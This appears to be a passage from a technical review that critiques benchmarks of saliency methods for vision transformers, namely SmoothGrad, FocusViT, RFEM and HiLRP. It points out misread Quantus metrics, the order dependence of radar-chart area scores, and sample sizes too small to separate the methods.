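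The benchmarks disagree sharply about SmoothGrad. It is the third most stable of thirteen methods on the first benchmark's ViT-Base and the least stable of eleven on the second's. The cause is probably the number of samples, the scaling or some other detail of the calculation. New random noise for each map could make SmoothGrad look unstable, but Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad also uses random noise and is the most stable method in the second benchmark.

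Yeh and colleagues' theorem shows that smoothing a saliency method can lower both its infidelity and its sensitivity, under conditions on the method's errors. The theorem compares a method only with its own smoothed version, so it doesn't imply that Grad-CAM will be more faithful than occlusion because Grad-CAM is more stable. Kowsar and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a challenge to the theory.

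Kowsar and colleagues report that occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, which they attribute to its deterministic sliding window. A deterministic method repeats its map for the same image, but perturbing the image should still change the scores at least slightly, so the zero calls for caution. The overall ranking does too, because it averages each method's rank over six metrics, and two of them have identical values in every row, so one result counts twice.

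### FocusViT and the area of a radar chart

Developers of new saliency methods use these scores as evidence that their methods are better. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, gives more weight to heads with large gradients, and adds up the maps from the later layers. It chooses the first layer to include by maximising insertion or deletion scores on a validation set. The paper compares the method with five others on ViT-Base models fine-tuned for five datasets.

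On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species, the Max-Sensitivity scores were 1.0004 for attention rollout, 1.0020 for Grad-CAM, 1.0035 for LRP and 1.0037 for FocusViT. The best and worst scores differ by only 0.3%, which is too little to rank the methods usefully. Such close agreement between four different methods is also odd. If the score divides the change in the map by the norm of the original map, an empty second map would give a score of 1, so the calculation needs checking.

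The faithfulness correlations on Flowers-102 are also close, at 0.0350 for FocusViT and 0.0323 for LRP. If the noise per image is similar to that in the thirteen-method benchmark and independent for the two methods, distinguishing them reliably would take roughly 58,000 images, but Flowers-102 has only about 8,000. FocusViT's lead is much larger on Caltech-101, where it scores 0.156 and the next best method scores 0.015.

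Ali and colleagues misread the parameter randomisation test when they describe a low score as "greater stability" under changes to the model's parameters. In Quantus, the toolkit they used, the score measures the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. A low score therefore means that the map changed, which is the desired result but the opposite of stability.

SHAP has the best score on this test on every dataset, between 0.0000 and 0.0001. It also has the worst Max-Sensitivity on every dataset, up to 58.6, and faithfulness correlations close to zero. One would expect these results from very noisy maps, which Binder and colleagues showed would rank first in any comparison by randomisation.

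Sparseness scores cause a similar confusion. Ali and colleagues treat lower values as better and conclude that FocusViT gives sparser maps, but in Quantus higher values mean sparser maps. FocusViT's score of 0.125 on Flowers-102 therefore means its maps are about as flat as those of attention rollout in the larger benchmark.

To combine the four scores, they rescale each from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, plot them on a radar chart and compute the enclosed area. With four axes, this area is

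$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_3)(r_2 + r_4)$$

where the r values are the rescaled scores in order around the chart. A method that is best on two neighbouring axes and worst on the other two gets 0.5. If the two good scores are on opposite axes, it gets 0. The total therefore depends on the order in which somebody happened to draw the axes. The rescaling also makes the stability axis nearly useless for Flowers-102. SHAP's score of 13.4 stretches the scale so far that FocusViT, LRP, Grad-CAM and rollout all get more than 0.999.

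### Filtering attention

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) provides a more useful comparison because its method, RFEM, has versions with and without a target class. RFEM multiplies the attention matrices across layers, separately for each head. It then sets values at least K standard deviations above that head's mean to 1 and the rest to 0. The final map is a weighted sum over the heads. RFEM-Class does the same after multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of the target class's logit.

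On MexCulture, a set of photographs of Mexican buildings in four classes, the results were:

| Method | Takes a target class | Local Lipschitz estimate (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM | No | 1.76 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| Attention rollout | No | 2.34 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| RFEM-Class | Yes | 3.59 | 0.878 | 0.282 |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 6.11 | 0.552 | 0.315 |
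| Grad-CAM | Yes | 6.22 | 0.820 | 0.414 |

The methods without a target class are the most stable. Adding the class to RFEM doubles its local Lipschitz estimate but improves both insertion and deletion, so choosing by stability alone would favour the version that does worse on both faithfulness tests. By contrast, the filtering that RFEM adds to rollout improves all three scores. Thresholding helps stability because a small change in attention has no effect unless it moves a value across the threshold.

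Ayyar and colleagues also tested two controls, a random map and a blurred spot in the centre of the image. They deleted patches from 5,000 ImageNet images in both orders and measured the gap between the results. The random map scored 0.02, the central spot 1.26, RFEM 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, so both RFEM versions scored well above a map that simply favours the centre. AttnLRP did best on these images.

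The researchers also compared the saliency maps with records of where people looked, and RFEM-Class matched these records best on MexCulture. They consider a match with human attention valuable even when an explanation is not strictly faithful, but it is evidence only of plausibility.

### Maps that add up

*HiLRP* (September 2026), which shares a first author with the thirteen-method benchmark, objects to several of the standard scores. LRP scores should add up to the logit, but when the researchers applied existing rules to transformers with windows or several resolutions, the total sometimes fell to zero deep in the network or grew several times too large.

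The faulty maps still localised well. For example, scores of 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01 add up to zero, but the first patch has the highest score and can count as a hit in the pointing game. A bell-shaped blob that is the same for every image also gets a near-perfect pointing-game score on datasets with large, centred objects.

The paper therefore evaluates maps in three other ways: whether the scores add up to the logit, whether they agree with Shapley values estimated by hiding segments of the image, and how much saliency falls on the object compared with a flat map. The first is a useful check on LRP, but a map that gives the entire logit to one corner pixel would also pass. Agreement with Shapley values is better evidence of faithfulness because estimating them involves changing the image, although the result depends on what replaces the hidden segments.

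The abstract of *HiLRP* reports a pointing-game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT, against 0.55 for "competing methods". In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, while SmoothGrad and VarGrad both scored 0.92. If the two evaluations are comparable, HiLRP's lead over the best competing methods is about 0.05 rather than 0.42.
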